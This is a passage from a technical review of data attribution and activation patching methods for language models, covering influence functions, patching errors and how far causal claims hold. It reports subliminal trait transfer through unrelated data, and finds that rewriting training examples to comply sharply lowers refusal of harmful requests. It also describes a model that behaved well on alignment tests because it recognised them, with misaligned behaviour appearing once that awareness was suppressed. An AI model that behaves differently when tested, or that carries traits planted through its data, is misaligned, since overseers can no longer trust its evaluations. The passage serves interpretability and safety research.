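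They then applied four changes to each group and to random groups of the same size:

- deleting the examples
- doubling their weight
- keeping each question but replacing the response with an abstention
- keeping each question but replacing the response with a direct answer.

Each time they retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order, and tracked abstention throughout training.

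Influence functions predict that deleting helpful examples or doubling harmful ones should make abstention rarer, and that deleting harmful examples or doubling helpful ones should make it more common. In practice, the effects were weak and inconsistent across the four models, and sometimes went the wrong way. Trying other weights did not produce a steady trend. Rewriting examples had consistent effects in both directions on all four models, and the effects were much larger for the selected examples than for random ones. The effect of rewriting helpful examples often came early and then faded, while the effect of rewriting harmful ones tended to build up later, though not in Gemma.

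They repeated the procedure with refusal of harmful requests, on OLMo 2 7B only, and the contrast appeared again. The table gives scores on one safety benchmark, where higher is safer and the unchanged model scores 0.792.

| Change to 2.5% of the examples | Supposedly helpful | Supposedly harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Weight doubled | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
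| Rewritten to refuse | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Rewriting the responses as refusals helped only when the examples were selected by influence. Rewriting them to comply did great damage even when the examples were random, so almost all of the effect on this benchmark came from the rewriting rather than the selection. Selection mattered more on another benchmark, HarmBench, where rewriting to comply lowered the score from 0.841 to 0.416 for helpful examples and to 0.631 for random ones. The safer models also refused more harmless requests. Their score on XSTest, which tests for this, fell from 0.516 to 0.252 when the helpful examples were rewritten as refusals.

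Rewriting is stronger than deletion because it also adds the effect of a new response. Suppose an example's original response shifts the parameters by g and the new response shifts them by g′. Deletion changes the total shift by −g, while rewriting changes it by g′ − g. If g is small, deletion has almost no effect, but g′ can still be large. An influence score estimates the effect of g on the output. The success of rewriting therefore shows that the selected questions are useful for teaching the model something new, but not that their original responses caused the behaviour.

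The choice of examples still mattered. Luo and colleagues also selected examples whose activations pointed most strongly along a direction for unanswerable questions. Replacing these responses with direct answers worked about as well as it did for the influence-selected examples, but replacing them with abstentions had much less effect, possibly because many of them already contained abstentions.

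Removing training data sometimes works better than rewriting it. When Xiao and Aranguri used their activation direction to pick 12,000 pairs, the rate of harmful answers was 3.3% after removing the pairs and 6.3% after switching them. The offending pairs directly rewarded the behaviour, so g was probably large and removing them was enough.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Some training data can give a model a trait without showing any visible sign of it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model with a trait generates text unrelated to that trait, and a second model acquires the trait by training on the text. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* introduces the idea with an example in which training on strings of numbers gives a model a preference for owls. In its original form, the effect depends on the two models being closely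 related.

Keyword search, a harmfulness classifier and a language model judge would all fail here, because they score content and a string of numbers contains nothing about owls. This includes the judge that did best on the financial advice. Reading the top-ranked examples would not help an investigator for the same reason. Gradients could in principle do better, because they depend on how this particular model responds to the numbers. But if every string carries a little of the trait, no small set of strings is responsible, and removing the top-ranked ones would again work no better than removing strings at random.

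Records of where data came from could still help, because a developer who knew which model had written the numbers could remove all of them without recognising the trait. Xiao and Aranguri removed data by source, though they used attribution to choose the sources. Deleting a whole category of data can also have a large effect when individual scores are unreliable, as deleting the worked examples did in the arithmetic experiments.

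### How far the methods disagree

Different attribution methods often give very different rankings of the same data. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models, using 1,000 documents each time. The methods belong to four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Rank correlations between gradient-based and embedding-based methods were negligible. Within families, only the embedding methods ranked documents in much the same order. These patterns were similar across models and tasks.

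One method can be a good substitute for another even when their correlation over all the documents is low. If two methods pick the same top ten of 1,000 documents and order the rest at random, their rank correlation is only about 0.03, but someone who reads just the top ten will see the same documents with either method. This explains little of the disagreement here, because a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking also showed strong agreement only between the embedding methods.

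Schoenegger and Roth instead tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods in the same family. But some methods, including gradient similarity and influence functions with a Hessian, predicted each other well even though their rankings were almost uncorrelated on average. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that such methods may be interchangeable in practice.

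That conclusion needs care, because they fit the prediction rule separately for each output and the rule can reverse the order. Its accuracy is therefore roughly (1 + |τ|)/2, where τ is the share of pairs that two methods rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. Two methods with exactly opposite rankings would score 100%. If accuracy is high while the average correlation is near zero, the methods must give similar rankings for some outputs and roughly opposite rankings for others. One method can then replace the other only for someone who knows which outputs get similar rankings and which get opposite ones.

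The comparison also can't show which of two conflicting rankings is better, because it doesn't remove any data. To find out, a developer would need to remove each list of suspect examples separately, retrain the model each time, and compare both results with the result of removing a random set of the same size.

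## What do interventions inside the model add?

Changing the prompt or the training data can show that a factor affects the output, but not what happens inside the model to produce that effect. To find out, researchers change the model's activations partway through a run. The usual method is activation patching, which replaces one activation with its value from a run on another prompt and measures the output again. Other names for it include interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

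### Swapping one activation

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, uses two prompts as an example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record an output measure, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".
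3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and token position with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Measure the output again and subtract the result of step 2.

If the measure is 4 for the Eiffel Tower prompt, −4 for the Colosseum prompt and 1 after the swap, then that one activation is enough to produce five eighths of the difference between the prompts.

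The patch tests a single route by which the landmark's name affects the answer, whereas writing "Eiffel Tower" into the prompt would change every later computation at once. Researchers can repeat the patch across layers and positions to map where the information travels. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues added noise to the words "Space Needle" until a model stopped answering "Seattle", then restored its original activations one at a time. The answer came back when they restored early MLP layers at the landmark's name, or later attention layers at the end of the prompt.

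The result of a swap can depend on its direction. Suppose two attention heads (units that move information between token positions) both pass on the landmark's name, and either is enough. Restoring one head in the noisy run brings "Seattle" back, but adding noise to one head in the intact run changes nothing. If the answer needs both heads, the results are reversed. Redundant and complementary documents in a prompt show the same two patterns. A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss one of them.

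### Estimating every swap from one gradient

A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads needs 1,024 patched runs per prompt to test each head once. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one backward pass. If a is a component's activation in the run being patched, a′ is its value in the other run and M is the output measure, then

true effect = M(a′) − M(a)

estimate = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a).

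This is a first-order approximation, and its largest error usually comes from curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the curvature error as ½δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a and H is the Hessian of M with respect to the activation. They compute it with a second backward pass, and for large swaps they repeat the calculation at several points between a and a′. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

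| Model and task | Attribution patching | With curvature, at five points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 48.7% |
| Pythia 410M, facts | 68.7% | 64.4% |

In the names task, the model has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The correction works well on this task but hardly at all on facts. Integrated gradients did no better on facts, with an error of 63.9% for Pythia at ten points along the path. This is odd because completeness should make the method nearly exact for a single component, given enough points. Either the slope of the output changes very sharply along the path, or the estimated and measured effects were not quite the same quantity.

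Even where its errors are moderate, attribution patching can misrank a single component. One GPT-2 head ranked 7th by its true effect on the names task but 27th by attribution patching, although the other 19 of the 20 most important heads were in the estimated top 20. *AtP* (2024) explains that the method can miss components when attention is saturated, so that its slope is nearly zero, or when large positive and negative effects cancel. Estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that they were about twice the measured effects and correlated only weakly with them (R² = 0.27).

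Patching a few components to measure their effects exactly can improve the estimates for the rest. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that many errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They patched a small sample of components, took the median error and added it to every estimate they had not checked. On Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computation to patch the components with the largest estimates.

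### Scores against measured effects

Testing every component is rarely practical in a language model, but Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, did so in a model of fly vision, a much smaller network with 604 classes of connection between cell types. In ten trained versions of the model, Dhawan replaced the signal of one connection class at a time with either zero or the connection's average signal on other films, and measured two responses to motion. Dhawan then compared the effects with attribution patching scores calculated for each kind of replacement.

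| Replacement assumed by the score | Replacement actually made | Rank correlation | True top 20 found in the score's top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.89 | 50% |
| Zero | Average | 0.13 | 49% |
| Average | Average | 0.87 | 66% |

The score with the 0.13 correlation predicts the effect of setting a connection to zero very well. The correlation was low because the experiment used a baseline other than zero. When the score and the experiment use the same baseline, the correlation rises to 0.87, but the score still misses about seven of the 20 most important connections. The exact figures may differ for language models, but matching the baselines should still be necessary.

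The mismatch can also come from the choice of output. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. They trained a small classifier, or probe, to tell positive from negative film reviews using the features in one layer of GPT-2, and scored 116 features with SHAP and two gradient methods. To measure each feature's effect, they either ablated it or increased its activation (steering), and recorded the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

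For a nonlinear probe, the three methods' scores had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the steering effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right. The low correlations are weaker evidence against SHAP, because its scores explain the probe's output, while the steering effects were measured in GPT-2. The probe may rely on features that GPT-2 hardly uses when choosing between those two words.

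The scores also did not predict whether steering a feature would make the output more positive or more negative. For a linear probe, the correlation was −0.05 for SHAP and 0.41 for the probe's own weights. This is probably because the SHAP scores were averaged over sentences. A feature's mean SHAP score here is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activation in 2,000 test sentences and in 100 reference sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the sign of that difference is largely due to chance. Scores for individual sentences predicted direction better than the averages did, but still weakly.

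In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a phrase expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, and checked whether the scores identified the changed features. A changed feature outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time after an addition but only 52% after a deletion, compared with 50% for random guessing. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

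### Ranking components that work together

Even accurate effects for single components are not enough to identify which group of components produces a behaviour. Dhawan ranked the fly model's connections by their true individual effects, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to zero. Reproducing the model's responses to motion took a median of 320 of the 604 connections. As with sentences in a prompt, there are too many possible groups to test them all.

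Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a ranking instead. Every component starts with a score of zero, and each training step works as follows:

1. Choose at random a number k of components to keep.
2. Turn each score s into a weight α = σ(s + c), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and c is whatever number makes the weights add up to k.
3. Run the model with each component's activation set to α times its normal value plus 1 − α times its value from a contrasting prompt.
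4. Adjust the scores in the direction that makes the original answer more likely.

For example, scores of 2, 0 and −2 give weights of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k is 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k is 2. Raising k raises every weight, so larger groups contain the smaller ones. One training run therefore ranks the components for every group size. The ranking applies to a set of prompts for one task, not to a single answer. The same procedure can rank changes to a model's parameters by their effect on a behaviour.

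The method scored 5.6 on the public leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark keeps a group of top-ranked components, replaces the others with their activations from the contrasting prompt, and measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer. Replacing every component gives 0 and the intact model gives 1, but there is no upper limit. A ranking whose groups all matched the intact model would score about 1, so 5.6 means that the selected groups favour the answer much more strongly than the whole model does.

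That is a good result for finding components that push the model towards an answer. But components that push against the answer also help determine the output, and a group scores better on this measure if it leaves them out. Arora and colleagues recognise the problem and add a second measure, which counts how often the original answer still beats the alternative and gives small groups more weight. On the second measure, their method scores either higher than integrated gradients or slightly lower, depending on the kind of component.

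### From a prompt effect to the heads behind it

Patching is most informative when it starts from an effect already established by changing the prompt. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) starts with the effect of irrelevant context. Putting "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, even though the added sentence contains no competing answer.

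In five models, they first replaced the output of the middle-layer attention heads at the last token with the output the same heads produce when the irrelevant text is absent. This restored 41% to 90% of the lost logit. Blocking those heads from attending to the irrelevant text raised the logit by at most 0.17. So the interference appears in the heads' output, but most of it does not come from the heads attending directly to the irrelevant text from the last token.

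They then searched all layers for heads that attend to the irrelevant text and support the right answer less when that text is present. These heads add content related to "Computers", but that content hardly reduces their support for "Berlin". Their support falls mainly because the question's words contribute less through these heads than they do without the irrelevant text.

Researchers blocked about ten attention heads per model from reading the context. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so if a head had put 20% of its attention on the context, blocking it increases the weight on everything else it reads by 25%. Across four models and four tasks with distracting material, blocking these heads recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy. Blocking 20 heads, some of which the model also needs for useful context, recovered only 30.5%.

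Replacing the whole activation at the last position with its value from a run without the distraction recovered 97.6%. Such a high figure is not very surprising, because the model predicts its next token from that position and the distraction had no effect on the replacement. The result shows that the damage can be undone there, but not which components caused it.

### From a head back to the training data

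In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) trace a model component back to the training examples that formed it. They modify the influence function to estimate each example's effect on how well the component does its job, and they compute the gradients and Hessian over only that component's parameters.

Their main subject is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict "B" next. In models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, they scored the training examples from the period in which these heads form. They then retrained the models over that period with up to 10% of the examples deleted or duplicated. Deleting high-scoring examples slowed the heads' development and duplicating them sped it up, while deleting or duplicating random examples made almost no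 difference. Many of the highest-scoring examples were very repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of nonsense.

These examples affect when the heads form more than whether they form. The heads eventually reached similar strength, and they kept developing even when training excluded a random 95% of the examples in part of that period. The scores also seem to identify a type of text rather than examples that matter only to one model. Synthetic text based on the smallest model's top examples raised the largest model's induction score by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for text based on the largest model's own top examples. For models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues only inspected the top examples, without retraining the models.

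The changes to the data also affected in-context learning, measured here by how much better the model predicts text late in a passage than at the start. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support the ability. But repetitive text could also teach a model to use earlier context in other ways, so the change in data may have affected the heads and the ability separately. Intervening on the heads helps to rule this out. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Crosbie and Shutova in which ablating induction heads made models worse at learning from a few examples in the prompt. Together, the two experiments make a better case than either one alone because they connect the data to the heads and the heads to the ability.

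### Unnatural activations and compensation

A patch can put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and natural activations lie within distance 1 of the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies about 1.41 from the origin. Grant and colleagues found departures from natural activations with all three common intervention methods they tested.

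The departure is harmless if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. In what Grant and colleagues call pernicious cases, it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. The output may then change exactly as the researcher predicted, even though the mechanism the researcher proposed didn't cause the change.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, includes a check for unnatural activations. It records the mean and covariance of each component's activations in ordinary runs, and flags a patched activation if its distance from the mean, adjusted for the covariance, is more than 2. That default looks too strict. For a normally distributed activation with 64 numbers, the typical distance is about 8, so the check would flag nearly every natural activation. Setting the threshold from held-out ordinary runs would avoid this. The check also can't detect unnatural combinations of activations,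 because it examines one component at a time. An activation copied whole from a real run is natural by itself, even if it never occurs alongside the other activations in the patched run.

Other components may also compensate for a patch. If removing one head lowers the answer's logit by 3 and a later head adds 2 in response, the measured effect is only 1. That is the correct net effect of the removal, but it understates what the first head contributes in a normal run. Repeating the patch with the later head held at its original activation would give the full 3.

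### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers have often tested claims about where a model stores a fact by editing that place and checking whether the answer changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit is incomplete evidence, because it doesn't show that changing the answer required editing that place, or that editing another place wouldn't have worked better. The paper reports differences between where causal methods locate facts and where edits succeed.

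The work on irrelevant context ran into a similar problem. Replacing the middle layers' attention output undid much of the interference, but when the context was helpful, it also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit. To choose where to intervene, Kukreja and colleagues had to locate both the interference and the heads that retrieve useful information, so that they could leave those heads alone.

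## When does an attribution score support a causal claim?

An experiment that supports one claim may not support a stronger one. For example, evidence about where a model stores a fact does not settle where to edit it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels by the evidence needed to answer them. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with a model that refuses some requests.

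| Level | Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses? | Records of ordinary runs |
| Intervention | Does overwriting those activations change how often it refuses? | Runs with the activations overwritten, compared with ordinary runs |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. What change in activations would have made it refuse? | The same case again with only that change |

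Evidence at one level is not enough for a claim at a higher one. For example, activations can predict refusal without affecting it if an earlier layer produces the activations and causes the refusal through a separate path.

An intervention on the prompt can show that a sentence makes an output more likely without establishing the counterfactual claim that a particular output would not have occurred without the sentence. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 60% of runs when the prompt contains a certain sentence and in 30% when it doesn't. If every run that would give a "yes" without the sentence also gives one with it, half of the "yes" answers given with the sentence would have happened anyway. If the sentence instead changes all of those runs to "no" and a different 60% of runs to "yes", none of them would have. From these rates alone, the chance that a particular "yes" depended on the sentence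 could be anything from 50% to 100%.

A researcher who saved the random numbers used to choose the model's words can delete a sentence from the prompt, rerun the model with the same numbers and get a definite answer about the sentence's effect, at least for that way of turning random numbers into words. Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong for changes to a sentence or an activation, because anyone with the model can repeat its computation exactly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a network and its inputs as a complete causal model for this reason. Joshi and colleagues' view is better founded for claims about concepts. "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" has no definite answer until someone specifies which activations count as recognising harm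 and what stays fixed when they change.

### Naming the quantity and the intervention

Joshi and colleagues argue that a claim about a model's internals should name its estimand and its class of interventions (the changes the claim covers). For example, "This attention head causes refusal" could mean different things, and one can be true while another is false. It could mean that setting the head's output to zero lowers the refusal rate on 200 test prompts, or that copying the head's output from a refused prompt into a harmless one makes the model refuse.

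One study compared 186 claims from 50 papers with what each paper's method can establish, and found that the wording of 53.5% of the claims allowed a stronger reading than the method supports. In a typical example, researchers patch some activations and then write about "the circuit" for a task, as if there could be only one. Language models classified the claims and agreed with one another only moderately. The scheme also treated hedged statements as unhedged, and a more lenient reading of conventional phrases lowers the figure to 47%. The study therefore measures how easily readers could misunderstand these papers, and provides little evidence about how many of the findings are wrong.

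### Is a useful result enough?

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes instead to judge methods by measured progress on a task that stands in for the real goal. Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. Anthropic's researchers derived a direction linked to this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. Misaligned behaviour then appeared at a rate of about 8%. The researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model, but they found a serious flaw in the tests.

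Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would work on the stand-in task but fail on the real goal. Google DeepMind itself describes such a case, where a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

The 8% is a good enough reason to distrust the original 0% and investigate further. But it is not enough to predict that the model will misbehave in 8% of comparable real situations, because subtracting the direction may have changed more than the model's awareness of being tested. To make that prediction, researchers would need to compare the result with the effect of subtracting other directions of the same size, and with the model's behaviour on realistic prompts that it does not recognise as tests.

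The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Google DeepMind lists side effects of the intervention as a core difficulty, and one of its suggested tasks is an interventional test: finding a minimal change to a prompt that alters a behaviour as predicted. The camps disagree about claims that go beyond the measured task. If a developer filters the training data and the retrained model no longer misbehaves in thorough tests, the developer can release that model without knowing why the filter worked. But to use the same filter on next year's model without testing it again, the developer needs a reason to think it will still work.

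### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Suppose a model reads a patient's record and predicts flu. Changing "fever" to "no fever" changes the prediction, so the word is a cause of the model's output, even though in the patient the flu causes the fever. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this distinction between causes of a model's output and causes in the world to settle a dispute about Shapley values.

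Their example is a model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data the two are always equal. When both are 1, the output is 1, compared with an average output of ½. Calculating Shapley values requires the expected output when an input is missing. The missing input can take the values that occur in the data alongside the known one, or all its usual values regardless of the known one.

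| Values used for the missing input | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Those that occur alongside the known input | ¼ | ¼ |
| All its usual values | ½ | 0 |

In the first row, x₂ gets credit because knowing x₂ reveals x₁, even though changing x₂ would never change the output. Janzing and colleagues recommend the second calculation, which corresponds to an intervention on the model's inputs. However, this calculation includes input combinations that never occur in the data, such as x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. These are harmless for a formula this simple, but for a language model they can be unnatural text.

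Joshi and colleagues classify SHAP, LIME and gradients as associational because these methods do not intervene on the process that generated the data. This is right for claims about patients, but it understates LIME's support for causal claims about the model, because LIME computes its scores by running the model on deliberately altered inputs. Joshi and colleagues themselves count editing a prompt, which also alters the model's input, as an intervention.

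A score of zero for x₂ does not mean the model is fair, either. If a lender's model uses only postcodes, and postcodes closely match religion, religion has no effect inside the model, but rejection rates still differ between religions.

### Ten copies of one fact

Suppose ten pages in a training corpus state the same obscure fact, and any one of them is enough for the model to learn it.

| Pages kept in the corpus | Probability of the right answer after training |
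|---|---|
| All ten | 0.9 |
| Any nine | 0.9 |
| Any one | 0.9 |
| None | 0.1 |

Each of the ten pages has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing all ten eliminates the answer, as with redundant documents in a prompt. If slightly reducing one page's weight also changes nothing, even an exactly computed influence function would rank these pages no higher than irrelevant ones. Shapley values would give each page some credit (0.08), but a datamodel fitted to random halves of the corpus would give it almost none.

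A training item is necessary if the answer disappears without it, and sufficient if adding it to a corpus that lacks the fact produces the answer. If only ten pages in a corpus state a fact, and any one of them is enough to produce the answer given the rest of the corpus, then each page is sufficient but none is necessary. The group is both. Removing pages one at a time would show only that no single page is necessary. To learn the rest, a researcher has to remove all ten and then add each one back on its own, which takes 12 training runs, including one with all the pages and one with none. Testing every combination would take 1,024. If the fact follows only from two pages read together, each page is necessary but neither is sufficient.

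A causal claim can also be about what happened in the actual training run. Suppose the model saw page 3 first, the probability of the right answer jumped, and the other nine pages changed it little. Then the model learned the fact from page 3, even though it would have learned it from page 7 if page 3 had been missing. Measuring the probability before and after the model trains on each page would show this. A publisher who says "the model learned this from us" may be making this kind of claim. A developer who wants to delete the fact instead needs to know the effect of removing all ten pages.

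In practice, the hard part is finding all ten pages. If the model still gives the answer after their removal, as happened with many answers when Sindlinger and colleagues filtered Wikipedia, the search may have missed a copy or the model may have inferred the fact from other text.

The same problem arises inside a network. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, components A and B each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Keeping only A and setting B to 0 reproduces the model's output for every input, as does keeping only B or keeping both. Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle whether A or B matters, because the two are interchangeable. But forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the explanation that only B matters. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that only A matters.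 These interventions test whether each component is sufficient, like putting one page back into a corpus without the fact.

### Features that accompany the real cause

Redundant items can each produce the effect, but a feature that has no effect can also look like a cause if it always appears beside a real one. Suppose a fine-tuned model starts refusing reasonable questions, and the highest-scoring training examples are all refusals of questions about medication that also carry the header "Patient forum". Each score applies to a whole example, so the scores can't show whether the topic or the header matters.

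A contrast between prompts can separate the two, provided that it includes each feature without the other. The table gives invented refusal rates.

| | With the header | Without the header |
|---|---|---|
| Medication question | 80% | 10% |
| Other question | 75% | 5% |

The header raises refusals by 70 percentage points and the topic by 5, so the finished model responds mainly to the header.

Retraining on a filtered corpus shows what the model would have learned from other data. Deleting every example with the header also deletes every medication refusal, so it cannot separate the header's effect from the topic's. The developer should instead remove only the header from each example and retrain. If the new model still refuses medication questions, it has learned to use the topic as its cue. A developer who tested only the header's effect would wrongly think the problem was solved.

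The contrast set can have the same flaw as the training data. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an internal feature labelled "honesty". If the honest texts used to find it are also more formal, the feature may track formality instead. Testing it on several sets of texts in which the honest texts are no more formal than the others would expose the mistake.

### When the model's outputs become its training data

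In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own graded attempts, so changing an early update also changes the data it later trains on. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, published in April 2026, distinguishes two estimands that match when the dataset is fixed but differ in this setting. Replay changes the update but keeps the later data fixed, while what the paper calls conditional intervention lets the altered model collect new data.

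Suppose that an early example lowers the model's final score by 2 points whatever data follow. It also makes the model more likely to try a harder strategy next, raising the chance from 20% to 60%, and training on that attempt raises the final score by 10 points. By replay, the example's effect is −2. If the model collects its own data, the effect is −2 + (0.6 − 0.2) × 10 = +2. In general, for small changes,

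effect = average replay effect + Σ_c (change in the probability of c) × (final score after c),

where c stands for each possible sequence of later data. The paper proves that the two effects can have opposite signs even when a learner makes only two choices between two options. MAGIC goes back through the batches that the model actually saw, so on a run like this it would estimate the replay effect.

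More replays generally would not show how the alteration changes the probabilities of later data. This is true even if a researcher knows the original probability of every possible sequence of later data and how the altered model would turn out after each one. An exception is when the model influences later data only through its own choices and the probabilities of those choices are known. A researcher can then reweight the recorded data by how much more or less likely the altered model would have been to produce them.

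This exception plausibly covers reinforcement learning with fixed prompts and a fixed grader, because a language model computes the probability of everything it writes. It does not cover a chatbot whose users ask different questions because of its earlier answers. Even where the exception applies, the weights can become unmanageably large. If each of 1,000 tokens became 1% more likely, the weight would be about 21,000. Replay is a good approximation when the learning rate is small and no choice is close to certain, because the gap then shrinks at least as fast as the square of the learning rate.

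Full removal needs a careful definition because the paper's largest reduction in weight cancels what the model learned from an event but leaves the event in the history. If later data depend on the history, this is different from the event never having happened.

### Null controls

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. It had tested a great many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. A null control guards against such results by repeating the analysis where the supposed effect cannot exist. If B null runs produce k results at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is

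p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of each layer of BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes trained on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Information about the words in a review can survive a pass through random layers, so a probe can succeed even if BERT has learned nothing about sentiment.

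For attribution methods, the paper suggests comparing the trained model with randomised models on the correlation between scores and measured effects. Randomised models are a poor baseline for this correlation, because exact leave-one-out scores would have a correlation of 1 with the effects of single removals in the trained model and in every randomised one. The p-value would then be 1 even though the scores are perfect. Randomised models are suitable for testing claims about what the network learned in training. To test whether scores predict effects, a researcher can shuffle the scores among the items and recalculate the correlation, which needs no new runs.

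For removals, the natural control is to remove random items. If removing the top-scoring 1% of documents lowers accuracy by 6 points, and 20 random removals of the same size each lower it by at most 4 points, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With only five random removals, the p-value could not fall below 1/6, however large the effect, and running more is difficult when each removal requires retraining a model. The random documents should also resemble the selected ones in length and subject, or the comparison may only show that medical documents matter more than other documents for medical questions. Even a well-matched control cannot reveal the influence of the ten redundant pages when a researcher removes them one at a time, because removing any one of them has the same effect as removing a random page.

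### Matching claims to experiments

The claims in the third column assume enough repeated runs to rule out chance.

| Method | Intervention it makes or approximates | Claim it supports alone | Experiment needed for a stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt contrast | Adding or changing one cue | This edit changes how often the behaviour occurs on these prompts | To show that the underlying trait matters, use several wordings of the cue, matched control edits and new prompts |
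| Leave-one-out deletion from the prompt | Removing one passage | The stored answer is more or less likely without this passage, given the rest | To find redundant sources, remove every copy and restore them one at a time |
| Surrogate models and datamodels | Removing many random sets of items | The item has this average effect over the removals sampled | To predict a particular removal, make that removal and measure the output |
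| Input gradients | Changing token embeddings very slightly | The output has this slope at the tested point | To show that a token matters, delete it, and delete random tokens for comparison |
| Influence functions | Slightly changing one example's weight near the finished model | These examples are worth testing | To show that a group contributed, retrain without it and without random groups, using several seeds |
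| Differentiating through training | Slightly changing one example's weight throughout one run | This run would respond in this way to a small reweighting | For large removals, retrain; for other runs, use new seeds; if the model generates its data, let it collect them again |
| Text search | None | The corpus contains this text | To show that the text contributed, retrain without it and its paraphrases |
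| Probing | None | A classifier can read this information from the activations | To show that the model uses the information, remove it from the activations and measure the output |
| Activation patching | Replacing an activation with its value from another run | This replacement changes the output on these prompts | To show that a component is necessary, patch in both directions and test for other routes |
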